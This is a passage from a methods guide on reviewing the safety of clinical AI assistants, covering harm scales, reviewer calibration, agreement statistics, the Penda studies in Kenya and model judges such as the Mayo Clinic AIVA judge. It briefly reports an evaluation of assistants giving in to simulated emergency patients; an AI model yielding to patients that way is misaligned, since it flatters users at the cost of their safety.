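| World Health Organization (WHO) classes | Severity | None, mild, moderate, severe, death |
| Adapted scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Severity | 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death) |
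| Healthy time lost | Likelihood and severity combined | Amount of healthy life lost |

The evaluators in Kenya rated likelihood and severity separately for the clinicians' notes, but the published results for the model's advice distinguish only between minor and major concerns. Readers therefore can't tell whether a major concern was a likely moderate injury or a remote chance of death.

The WHO classes come with written definitions. Clinicians used them to rate wrong treatment steps in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which defines mild harm, for example, as a symptom with little or brief loss of function that needs minimal treatment at most. The American scale has more levels, but some overlap. In the version that Williams, Bains and colleagues adapted, levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury, so reviewers would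 struggle to choose between them.

Averages on such scales can hide the worst errors. In the emergency summaries, the mean score was only 0.57 out of 7, but one error scored 6 because GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. An operator should therefore report the number of errors at each level.

Abaluck and colleagues combined likelihood and severity by asking how much healthy life a patient would lose on average if a clinic followed the plan:

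expected loss = chance of harm × healthy time lost if the harm occurs

A 1% chance of death for someone with 40 healthy years left is an expected loss of 0.4 healthy years, or 146 days. A week of illness at half of normal health, if it is certain to happen, is a loss of 3.5 days. To make this scale of expected loss easier to use, the researchers tied its cut-off points to clinical mistakes common in the area and made separate versions for adults and children. Physicians first chose a range and then a point within it. Reviewers can use the method to compare very different errors, but it depends on probability estimates, which clinicians often get wrong.

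### Counting what the reply left out

A reply can be entirely accurate and still be dangerous because it doesn't tell the user to go to hospital. Reviewers easily miss such omissions because there is no sentence to mark as wrong.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in a benchmark based on 100 real requests from doctors to specialists. Physicians wrote 4,249 possible actions for these cases, and specialists rated how beneficial or harmful each would be. The researchers could then count both the harmful actions that a model recommended and the necessary ones that it left out. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A form that recorded only harmful statements would have given a perfect score to a reply that recommended nothing, even though such a reply would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

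Writing such a list for every conversation would take too long, but reviewers can note two or three essential actions before they read the reply. The form should have separate questions about harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. Mwaniki and colleagues used separate items for omissions, likelihood of harm and extent of harm when they rated answers to written Kenyan cases.

Definitions of hallucination also vary. Agweyu and colleagues counted any fabricated or clinically inaccurate content as a hallucination. Williams, Bains and colleagues did so only if the correct information was missing from the original note, and otherwise called the error an inaccuracy. Eight of the 50 hallucinations in the Kenyan study contradicted the clinician's note, so at least some of them would probably have counted as inaccuracies in the American study. In another 20 cases, the Kenyan evaluators had not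 explained the problem clearly enough for anyone to classify it later. Reviewers can avoid that by copying the faulty sentence into the form and adding a line about what is wrong with it.

### Training and calibration

The 30 Kenyan evaluators attended a half-day workshop, where they went through example cases from outside the study sample. Each then rated the same 30 records as a calibration test. Four of the study's authors had already rated those records independently and met to agree on a reference answer for each question.

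The pass rule allowed small differences from the reference answers. On a question with several levels, an answer one step away was acceptable if it had the same general meaning. If the reference answer was "yes, with some gaps", for instance, no form of "no" was acceptable. Yes-or-no questions had only one right answer. For severity of harm, an evaluator could confuse low with moderate, or severe with life-threatening, but not moderate with severe. To pass, evaluators could be one step away on no more than half of their answers and never two or more steps away.

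All 30 passed. That may mean that the workshop was effective, but it also means that the test did not remove anyone. It probably also contained too few dangerous replies. If the 30 records were typical of the sample, only about two contained potentially harmful advice, and the chance that none contained a major safety concern was:

(1 − 0.025)³⁰ = 0.47

The evaluators may therefore have passed without showing that they could recognise a major concern. This could help explain why one evaluator, who read at most 120 of the records (about 8%), reported 10 of the study's 37 major concerns. Without that evaluator's records, the rate of major concerns would fall from 2.5% to about 2%. The evaluator may have been too strict or may have noticed problems that others missed. A calibration set with ten known harmful replies could have shown which.

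Two of the four authors who set the reference answers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, worked at Penda and, according to the later trial report, held stock options in the company. Nothing suggests they were lenient, but outside doctors would have been better.

Other teams have used shorter or more gradual training. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental-health conversations, clinicians discussed the rating form and then rated five practice transcripts. The *SAFE-Teen* team clarified its criteria over two calibration rounds, with 10 and then 20 conversations, although some criteria remained hard to rate. Korom and colleagues gave reviewers a model example for every score and held frequent "office hours" for questions. These sessions help because new kinds of cases keep appearing after the workshop, but the answers should go to all reviewers so that they apply the same rule.

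### Sharing out the records and settling disagreements

Agweyu and colleagues divided the remaining records into batches of 30. They limited each evaluator to six batches to reduce fatigue, and each read two to four. Fatigue is a bigger concern with longer forms. *K-Bench* had 107 items for each transcript, and its six clinicians filled in 51,146 items in total, about 8,500 each. The rating platform gave them one transcript at a time. An operator can check for fatigue by repeating an earlier record in a later batch and comparing the reviewer's two sets of answers.

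A second evaluator, who did not know the first one's scores, scored a random 10% of the Kenyan records. The researchers used the paired scores to measure agreement. Only one evaluator scored each of the other 90%.

The later trial had a stricter procedure for deciding whether treatment had failed. Two physicians reviewed each reported event independently, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had used the assistant. If they disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still could not agree, a third physician decided. For *K-Bench*, the researchers kept the most common answer and sent ties to adjudication. Majority voting is quicker than discussion, but the majority can outvote the only reviewer who noticed a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

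Having two people read every record in the Kenya study would have nearly doubled the work. A second reader could instead have read all 115 records with potentially harmful advice and a random tenth of the rest. This would have taken about 250 second readings, compared with the study's 147 or so. The random tenth is essential because rereading only the 115 records could lower the estimated rate of potentially harmful advice but not raise it.

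### What a review costs

The model's advice cost about half a US cent per visit. The study does not report what the evaluators cost, so the figures here are a rough estimate. If each reading took 10 minutes, about 1,616 readings would take 269 hours. Training and calibration would add about nine hours per evaluator, or 270 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the total would be about $8,100, or $5.50 per record, which is about a thousand times the cost of generating the advice.

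With ten evaluators instead of 30, preparation would take only 90 hours. Each evaluator would read about 160 records, still within the six-batch limit, but one unusually strict or lenient evaluator would affect a tenth of the results. An operator that plans to repeat the review could avoid most of this trade-off by keeping the same trained group, since it would need to run the workshop only once.

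### What the Kenyan review found

| Finding | Visits out of 1,469 | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reply contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% (2.5–4.5%) |
| Reply fully or mostly followed local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% (98.4–99.5%) |
| Reply contained potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% (6.5–9.3%) |
| – major safety concern | 37 | 2.5% (1.8–3.5%) |
| – minor safety concern | 78 | 5.3% (4.2–6.5%) |
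| Clinician did not change the note in response | 917 | 62% (59.9–64.9%) |

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose clinicians had received potentially harmful advice, and found no adverse outcomes from the advice. In 48 of the 115 visits, the clinician had not acted on it.

A reply can be rated as following guidelines and still contain potentially harmful advice. Only 14 replies failed to follow local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 replies with potentially harmful advice followed them fully or mostly. A reply several paragraphs long may follow the guidelines on everything except one drug. There was a similar gap in the study of breathing support, where 95% of the model's recommendations were consistent with guidelines but the physicians agreed with only 65%. An operator should therefore not present a high rate of guideline agreement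 as evidence of safety.

The 7.8% also includes problems other than dangerous new suggestions. Although the question was about "actively harmful" recommendations, the evaluators recorded a missing critical diagnosis in 37 of the 115 cases. Agweyu and colleagues later audited the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such omissions can still harm patients, but the clinician might have made the same mistake without the assistant.

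Evaluators found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' own first notes and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 9%, so many of the notes the assistant worked with already contained a risk. These figures can't be compared directly with the 7.8%, because the evaluators answered different questions about the notes and the advice.

### Why Penda's own audit found nothing unsafe

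Penda's earlier audit covered 100 randomly chosen cases from the early use of the same generation of the tool. According to Korom and colleagues, the in-house quality team scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), with 3 as neutral. The team gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4, 14 a 3 and none a 2 or 1. It could not judge the remaining case because the clinician had written too little.

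If 7.8% of the replies had been harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been:

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ = 0.0003, or about 0.03%

Sampling error is therefore not a credible explanation for the difference. But if the quality team counted only what the later evaluators called major concerns, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 is (1 − 0.025)⁹⁹, or about 8%. The audit is compatible with the later rate of major concerns, though not with the overall rate of potentially harmful advice.

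Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The audit described harmful replies broadly, including those with unnecessary tests and inappropriate diagnoses, but it gave each reply only one score, for overall quality. A reply with five good suggestions and one wrong drug could reasonably get a 3 or even a 4. In the later review, evaluators answered a separate question about harmful advice, so the good suggestions could not offset the harmful one.

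The reviewers differed too. The quality team worked for the organisation introducing the tool, while the later evaluators were hired for the study and had trained on a detailed form. The quality team also knew the clinics better and may have recognised that some odd-looking advice was harmless there.

The replies may have differed. The later review included only the assistant's most comprehensive kind of advice, and longer replies have more chances for mistakes. If 0.8% of individual recommendations were harmful, a reply with ten recommendations would have a 7.7% chance of containing at least one harmful one, while a reply with three would have a 2.4% chance. The model may also have changed. Penda introduced the tool in February 2024, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so an audit in the first weeks would have covered an earlier model.

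In the later trial at the same clinics, six family physicians reviewed 1,000 replies in which a newer version of the assistant had raised a red alert. They rated 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. The drop from the earlier 7.8% to a combined 4.2% doesn't show that the tool had become safer, because these replies came from a different version and only from visits with a red alert.

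To find out why its audit and the later review disagreed, Penda could mix the 99 old replies with some from the later review and give them all to trained evaluators who don't know which are which. If the evaluators found potentially harmful advice in about eight of the old replies, the audit's form or its reviewers would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If they found almost none, the replies had probably changed between the audit and the later review. At 10 minutes each, rereading the 99 replies would take less than 17 hours.

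## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Another 30 doctors reading the same Kenyan records would probably not have arrived at exactly 7.8%. To measure how much a result depends on the reviewer, an organisation gives some conversations to two reviewers who work separately, and compares their ratings before anyone settles the disagreements. Several statistics can summarise the comparison, and agreement on the same ratings may look excellent by one statistic and poor by another.

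### The main statistics

Percent agreement is the share of conversations that both reviewers put in the same category. On a scale with several levels, researchers may also report within-one-point agreement, the share of conversations on which the two ratings differ by no more than one point. Both figures are easy to understand, but chance can make them high. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations).

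Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers calculate chance agreement by multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each category and adding the results. If one reviewer flags 20% of conversations and the other flags 30%, they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, kappa is (0.81 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

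Fleiss' kappa suits reviews in which many people each read part of the sample, so there is no fixed pair of reviewers to compare. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match within each conversation, averaged over all conversations. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

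weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed share) ÷ (sum of weight × share expected by chance)

The sums run over every possible pair of ratings, and matching ratings have a weight of zero. The weight for other pairs is commonly the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, confusing "none" with "severe" then counts nine times as much as confusing "none" with "mild".

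For numerical scores, such as the total on a long form, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between conversations ÷ (variance between conversations + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)

With variances of 6, 1 and 3, the result is 0.6. Some versions leave out the variance between reviewers, which here would raise the result to 0.67. Leaving it out is acceptable for ranking conversations from best to worst, but a safety review should include it, because a reviewer who scores everything a point lower will change the share of conversations that fail.

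Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, had two vascular surgeons rate 110 chatbot answers to test questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery. The surgeons gave the same overall quality score to 93.6% of the answers, and weighted kappa was 0.83. They gave the same score less often, to 89.1% of the answers, when rating whether an answer showed such things as its author and date, but weighted kappa was higher, at 0.90. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the surgeons could often match by chance on quality because most answers received a 4 out of 5.

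### When unsafe conversations are rare

Safety ratings are an extreme case of this, since nearly every conversation gets the same rating. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| First reviewer does not flag | 10 | 975 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

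Two reviewers who each flag 15 of the same 1,000 conversations might agree on 980 of them, or 98%. If they each flagged 15 at random, they would still agree on 0.015² + 0.985² = 97.05% on average. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives 0.0095 ÷ 0.0295, or about 0.32.

Positive agreement ignores the conversations that neither reviewer flagged:

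positive agreement = 2 × flagged by both ÷ (2 × flagged by both + flagged by only one)

Here that is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. When one reviewer flags a conversation, there is a one-in-three chance that the other has flagged it too.

Researchers sometimes call the combination of 98% agreement and a low kappa a paradox and blame the statistic. In this example kappa is right to be low, because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 25 conversations that either of them flagged. If both flag the same share of conversations, the two measures are closely linked:

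kappa = (positive agreement − share flagged) ÷ (1 − share flagged)

When the share flagged is tiny, kappa and positive agreement are almost the same number.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, that stays high when a category is rare. It has the same form as kappa, but for two categories it sets chance agreement at 2 × share flagged × (1 − share flagged), using the average of the two reviewers' shares. In the example, chance agreement falls to 3% and AC1 is 0.98. But if the reviewers had each flagged 15 conversations with none in common, AC1 would still be a misleading 0.97, while positive agreement would be zero. An operator that reports AC1 should also report positive agreement.

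None of these statistics can show which reviewer was right about the 20 disputed conversations, so the same table fits very different rates of unsafe conversations. If every flag raised by only one reviewer was a false alarm, only five conversations were unsafe, a rate of 0.5%. If every flag was correct and the reviewers missed cases independently, each reviewer found a third of the unsafe conversations. There were then about 45 in total, a rate of 4.5%, including about 20 that both reviewers missed.

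Estimates of agreement are also uncertain when reviewers flag few conversations. Two reviewers read 1,000 conversations each, and the second flagged five of the 15 that the first had flagged. That is a third, with an interval from about 12% to 62%. Zhong and colleagues had the same problem when surgeons rated potential clinical risk. Exact agreement was 98.2%, but weighted kappa was 0.49, with an interval from about 0 to 1. Those figures are consistent with both surgeons flagging one answer and each flagging one more that the other had passed. A senior surgeon then settled the ratings and flagged three answers, so each of the first two surgeons had apparently missed one.

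The Ash audit had slightly lower percent agreement than the invented example but much more reliable ratings. The psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 sessions, or 97%, and a third psychologist settled the other 11. Clinicians confirmed a risk in about 23% of the sessions they reviewed, so there were many positive cases on which reviewers could disagree. Stamatis and colleagues used three labels. If we reduce these to risk or no risk and assume that both psychologists found a risk equally often, kappa is about 0.91 and positive agreement is about 93%.

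That kappa applies only to sessions that the model judge had flagged and the live classifier had missed. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of at-risk conversations, wrongly flag 2% of the others and make their mistakes independently. Their skill stays the same, but kappa changes with the sample:

| Share of conversations truly at risk | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 23% | 93% | 0.79 |
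| 1% | 96% | 0.27 |

The psychologists' agreement on flagged sessions therefore doesn't show how well clinicians would agree on the audit's 600 random sessions, of which only six involved a risk. For the same reason, a drop in kappa after a team changes how it selects conversations doesn't necessarily mean that its reviewers have become worse.

### The Penda and OpenAI study

Rarity does not explain the disagreement between reviewers in the largest test of agreement among these reviews. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

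The 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which group a visit belonged to, or that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians rated the notes independently.

The reductions below come from the main study period, which began on 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates without the tool are calculated from the published relative and absolute reductions.

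| Part of the visit | Ratings within one point | Kappa on whether there was an error | Error rate without the tool | Relative reduction with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 77.8% | 0.26 | 28% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Investigations | 66.0% | 0.29 | 35% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.23 | 35% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.22 | 57% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

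Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in all four areas, though the reduction for investigations was barely distinguishable from chance. If the results held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of them.

Korom and colleagues describe the kappas as fair agreement, the usual label for values between 0.21 and 0.40, but the label makes the agreement sound better than it was. For treatment, a kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians agreed in about 61% of visits on whether there had been an error, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Physicians saw a treatment error in roughly half of all visits, so the low agreement can't be explained by errors being rare.

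Within-one-point agreement makes the ratings look more reliable than they were. If physicians scored 10% of visits a 1, 25% a 2, 30% a 3, 25% a 4 and 10% a 5, two unrelated ratings would fall within a point of each other 64% of the time, close to the 66% agreement for investigations. The measure also counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, although only one of those scores meant an error in this study.

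The physicians had video training, office hours, and model examples that three physician investigators had agreed on. But they had to judge care from a short written note, and most of them did not work in the country where the care was given. Answers to questions such as whether a treatment plan was high quality also depend a lot on personal standards.

The ratings were still informative. Physicians who had not seen the alert colours found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Diagnosis and history-taking showed the same pattern. For investigations, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, even though the physicians agreed with each other slightly more on investigations than on anything else. Agreement between reviewers therefore does not guarantee that they and the tool are detecting the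 same problem.

### What noisy ratings do to a result

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, missing a real error or marking sound care as wrong. Both affect the measured rate:

measured rate = (share of errors caught × true rate) + (share of sound visits wrongly marked × (1 − true rate))

Suppose clinicians make errors in 20% of visits without a tool and 10% with it. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors and wrongly mark 20% of the sound visits as containing errors. They will measure an error rate of 30% without the tool and 25% with it. The tool halved the errors, but the study will report a reduction of only 17%. Two such reviewers would have a kappa a little under 0.2, not much lower than that of the physicians in the Penda study.

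The measured difference between two groups is:

measured difference = true difference × (share of errors caught − share of sound visits wrongly marked)

If reviewers do better than chance and make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, their errors shrink the measured difference between the groups but do not, on average, reverse it. The difference can still show up in a large sample, which is why the Penda study could find clear effects despite such low agreement.

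Kappa also gives a rough idea of how much the difference has shrunk. If reviewers are equally good and err independently, and the measured rate is close to the true one, kappa is about the square of the bracket in the formula. A kappa of 0.22 puts the bracket at about 0.47, so the measured drop of about 7 percentage points in treatment errors could correspond to a true drop of about 15. That estimate is not reliable enough to quote as a finding, because it depends on reviewers making the same mistakes in both groups.

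In the Penda study, differences in note-taking may have biased the physicians' ratings. AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and a physician reading a fuller note may see fewer errors even if the patient received the same care. In Agweyu and colleagues' later trial, clinicians with the assistant had higher odds of writing a comprehensive note (odds ratio 1.68). Abaluck and colleagues criticise the Penda study on similar grounds, arguing that a review of records tests whether the record is consistent with itself and can't account for what the clinician missed or chose not to write down. Such bias can make a tool look better than it is, and adding more raters would not remove it.

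For a review without a comparison group, noise is a more serious problem, since it can move the rate in either direction. Two very different situations would each produce a measured rate close to the Kenyan review's 7.8%:

| True rate of harmful advice | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 80% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 14% | 50% | 1% | 7.9% |

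The published interval of 6.5% to 9.3% accounts only for sampling error. Doubling the number of records would narrow the interval but would not help decide between 3% and 14%. That requires mixing in replies that a panel has already judged safe or unsafe, and counting how many of each kind the reviewers get right.

### How one reviewer can move a result

When harm is rare, a single strict reviewer can noticeably change the total. In the Kenyan review, one evaluator reported 10 of the 37 major concerns. That evaluator reported a major concern in at least 8.3% of the records they read, compared with about 2% for the others.

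Chance is unlikely to explain this evaluator's number of major concerns. At the other evaluators' rate, someone with the maximum of 120 records would be expected to report two or three, and the probability of reporting ten or more would be about 1 in 5,000. The probability that any of 30 evaluators would report that many is still below 1%. If the study team assigned the records at random, this evaluator either had a lower threshold for major concerns or noticed more problems. Agweyu and colleagues later found in an audit that many of the major concerns were judgement calls, which suggests a lower threshold, but they didn't report how many of those calls were this evaluator's.

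Differences between reviewers also make the usual confidence interval too narrow. Ratings from the same reviewer resemble each other, as conversations from the same user do, so the design effect applies here too. With 1,469 records shared among 30 doctors, each read about 49. If the correlation between one doctor's ratings were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4, and the review would be about as informative as 430 records each read by a different doctor.

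Agweyu and colleagues use a supplementary table to report agreement on the 10% of records that had two readings. In the article itself, they say only that some variability persisted. Their evaluation data are public, so other researchers can also calculate positive agreement.

Any estimate of agreement on harmful advice from that subset would be imprecise, because 147 pairs would contain only about 11 records that a given evaluator considered harmful. If the estimated kappa were 0.4, its interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would require about 1,050 pairs, which means reading about 70% of the sample twice.

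The review used Fleiss' kappa for yes-or-no questions and Kendall's W for questions with ordered answers, such as the quality of the clinician's note. W is poorly suited to this purpose because it only measures whether reviewers rank the records in the same order. It ignores strictness, so two reviewers get a perfect score even if one rates every note one level lower than the other. With two reviewers, W also equals (1 + their rank correlation) ÷ 2, so unrelated rankings score 0.5, which would count as moderate agreement on the benchmarks that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Weighted kappa would have avoided both problems.

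### Reducing disagreement

The obvious remedy is to have more people rate each conversation and average their ratings. How much this helps depends on how well they agree to begin with:

reliability of the average = k × kappa ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × kappa]

If kappa is 0.6, adding a second reviewer per conversation raises reliability to 0.75. If kappa is 0.22, as it was for treatment errors in the Penda study, a second reviewer raises reliability only to 0.36, and reaching 0.8 would take about 14 physicians for every visit. Operators are unlikely to pay for that, so when agreement is this low, the team should first change the question it asks reviewers.

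Double rating is also an inefficient way to estimate an overall rate. If reviewers have time for 2,000 readings, reading 2,000 conversations once gives a narrower interval than reading 1,000 twice. Second readings are justified when a decision rests on individual conversations, as with the three failures in the Ash audit, and any review needs a modest number of them to measure agreement.

Adjudication can give one person a large influence over the reported unsafe rate. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the third reviewer gets 20 disputed cases. If that reviewer judges all 20 safe, the unsafe rate is 0.5%, and if they judge all 20 unsafe, it is 2.5%. The Ash audit had 11 disputed sessions and only three failures. Stamatis and colleagues don't report what the disputes were about, but if one was about whether Ash had offered crisis resources, the third psychologist's decision could have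 changed the number of failures by a third.

Adjudication also doesn't correct cases in which both reviewers made the same mistake. It removes every disagreement from the final data, so the team has to save the original ratings. Zhong and colleagues calculated agreement from the original ratings and published both surgeons' scores beside the final ones, which lets readers see where the senior surgeon's decision mattered.

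A rater-effect model deals with strictness directly. In its simplest form, it assumes:

log-odds of a flag = overall level + riskiness of the conversation + strictness of the reviewer

The log-odds of a probability p is ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The model estimates strictness by comparing reviewers on the conversations they share, or by comparing their flag rates if the team assigned conversations at random. It can then estimate the flag rate an average reviewer would have reported. If one reviewer got all the emergency cases and shared none of them, the model can't separate that reviewer's strictness from how dangerous the cases were.

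The average reviewer can be wrong. If nine of ten doctors overlook an interaction between two drugs, the model will classify the tenth as too strict, so an operator should use the model to find unusual reviewers and then read what they flagged. A simpler check that needs no model is to recalculate the rate with each reviewer left out in turn and publish the lowest and highest results.

Narrower questions probably improve agreement most. To answer "Was the advice safe?", a reviewer has to decide what counts as advice, how likely harm must be and how much of it is acceptable. Two doctors are much more likely to agree on whether a dose exceeded the guideline's maximum for the child's weight, or whether the reply told a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. The physicians in the Penda study also ticked specific failings from a list, such as a missing diagnosis or one too specific for the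 evidence. In a pilot, a team can calculate positive agreement for each item and rewrite the ones reviewers can't agree on.

Narrow questions cover only the failures that someone thought of in advance. If a form contains nothing else, reviewers could reach excellent agreement and still miss a new kind of harm. The form should also include one open question about any other danger, and the team should expect poor agreement on it.

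### When both reviewers may be right

Disagreement sometimes reflects real uncertainty in medicine, though all these remedies treat it as measurement error. One doctor would send a patient with mild, unusual chest pain to hospital while another would arrange a test for the next morning, and neither would be wrong. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that experts may differ on what is appropriate, especially when the notes contain little detail. This may also explain the split between academic and on-site physicians in the Nigerian study. Forcing a single label on such cases makes the final rate look more certain than the medical knowledge behind it.

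On this view, a review should publish the reviewers' disagreement alongside the rate. For the 1,000 conversations, it would report that both reviewers considered five unsafe and that one of them considered another 20 unsafe. A hospital that can tolerate very little risk might act on all 25, while an engineer looking for clear faults would start with the five.

Some disagreements between reviewers are legitimate differences of opinion, but others are oversights, as when a tired reviewer doesn't notice that a dose is ten times too high. An operator could classify every embarrassing case as a difference of opinion. To tell the two apart, the team can show each reviewer the other's written reason, without a name, and ask for a second rating. A reviewer who overlooked the dose will normally change the rating. If both reviewers keep their original ratings, the team should count the conversation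 as disputed and publish a short version of both reasons.

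## Using language models as judges in place of clinicians

In two-stage screening, clinicians still decide which flagged conversations are unsafe. Some reviews skip that stage and publish the model's ratings as the result, mainly to save money. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, puts expert assessment at $5 to $10 per query. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, paid about a sixth of a US cent for each call to a strong model judge, although the texts were short. Fatigue also doesn't affect a model's ratings. But if the model misinterprets a rule, it will repeat the mistake wherever the rule applies, and rating more conversations won't average the error out.

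### Building and testing a judge

The team first turns the clinicians' rating form into written instructions for the model, with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. Narrow questions work best for model judges too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, concludes that these judges are informative when the rubric fits one specific kind of clinical output.

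The judge also needs the right context. In the invented case of the feverish child, a judge given only the assistant's input would see a weight of 26 kilograms and approve the 390 milligrams, a normal dose for that weight. To catch the error, it would need the child's age or the reading from the scale.

Next, the team decides how many times to run the judge on each conversation and how many flags count as a positive result. The Ash audit used four runs and, by December, required three flags. Extra runs won't correct false information the judge model has learned about a drug.

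Finally, the team compares the judge with clinicians on conversations that nobody used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. It should split the data by patient, because two conversations with the same patient may be nearly identical. The test set also needs about 138 unsafe conversations to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. If 1% of conversations are unsafe, a random sample would need about 13,800 conversations to include that many, so most teams will have to add unsafe cases deliberately.

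A model judge can agree closely with clinicians overall and still miss one type of case entirely. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had two physicians and a panel of three model judges rate 95 conversations with simulated emergency patients. Kappa between the panel and each physician was 0.957 and 0.936 on whether the assistant had given in to the patient. But the physicians labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations "avoidance", a category the panel never used.

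### The Mayo Clinic validation

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on real patients' questions. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 interactions with AIVA, an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from procedures.

The judge used a decision tree to assign one of four labels to each interaction. It first classified the question as within or outside AIVA's scope. It then assessed whether AIVA had properly answered an in-scope question or properly declined an out-of-scope one. Two physicians had already labelled each interaction independently and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help where necessary. The judge's label matched the physicians' final label in 93.1% of interactions, with a kappa of 0.852.

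The team tuned the judge's instructions on 132 invented questions that two physicians had put to AIVA. Once satisfied with the results, it froze the instructions and applied them to the real interactions, so the judge was tested only on interactions the team had not used for tuning.

For a safety review, the main question is whether the judge catches bad answers:

| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct | Total |
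|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge: incorrect | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge: correct | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

Collaco and colleagues count a correct answer as the positive result, so the 94.6% they call sensitivity is specificity in a review that looks for errors. The judge correctly identified 322 of the 357 incorrect answers, so its sensitivity to errors was 90.2%.

The judge estimated that AIVA handled 71.1% of interactions correctly, close to the physicians' 72.2%. The totals match partly because the judge's 50 false alarms nearly cancel out its 35 misses, and that balance depends on the share of answers that are incorrect. If only 1% were incorrect, the same judge would flag about 6.2% of answers, and only about one in seven of those flags would be right.

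The researchers examined the 50 false alarms and found that in half of them, the judge had considered the answer incomplete or too vague. They did not analyse the 35 misses in the same way, although those matter more for safety. "Incorrect" covers everything from a missing detail to a failure to send someone to hospital, so the 90.2% doesn't show how well the judge catches dangerous answers.

The analysis treated all interactions as independent, although each patient contributed an average of about 11. The researchers acknowledge that this may make their intervals too narrow. If the correlation within patients were 0.1, the design effect would be about 2, and the interval around the 93.1% figure would widen from 91.7–94.5% to about 91.1–95.1%. The clustering therefore doesn't undermine the main result, unless a few patients asked most of the questions.

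A bigger concern is that the judge and AIVA ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had a separate knowledge base, but its main evidence was the material AIVA had retrieved for its answer. If the model is wrong about when a patient should stop taking a blood thinner, AIVA may give the wrong advice and the judge may approve it. The physicians' labels would expose such shared errors in this study, but that check will be missing once the judge works alone. The researchers ran the judge on its most repeatable setting and left testing repeated runs and other judge models to future work.

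They recommend using the judge to help physicians rather than replace them, and the wider evidence supports that. They cite a study of questions from community health workers in which the best judge matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria.

### The graders in the Penda study

In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians who rated clinicians' notes. On whether there had been an error in history-taking, kappa with the physicians was 0.283 for GPT-4.1 and 0.306 for o3, compared with 0.260 between two physicians. Yet the models generally found larger benefits from the AI tool:

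| Relative reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
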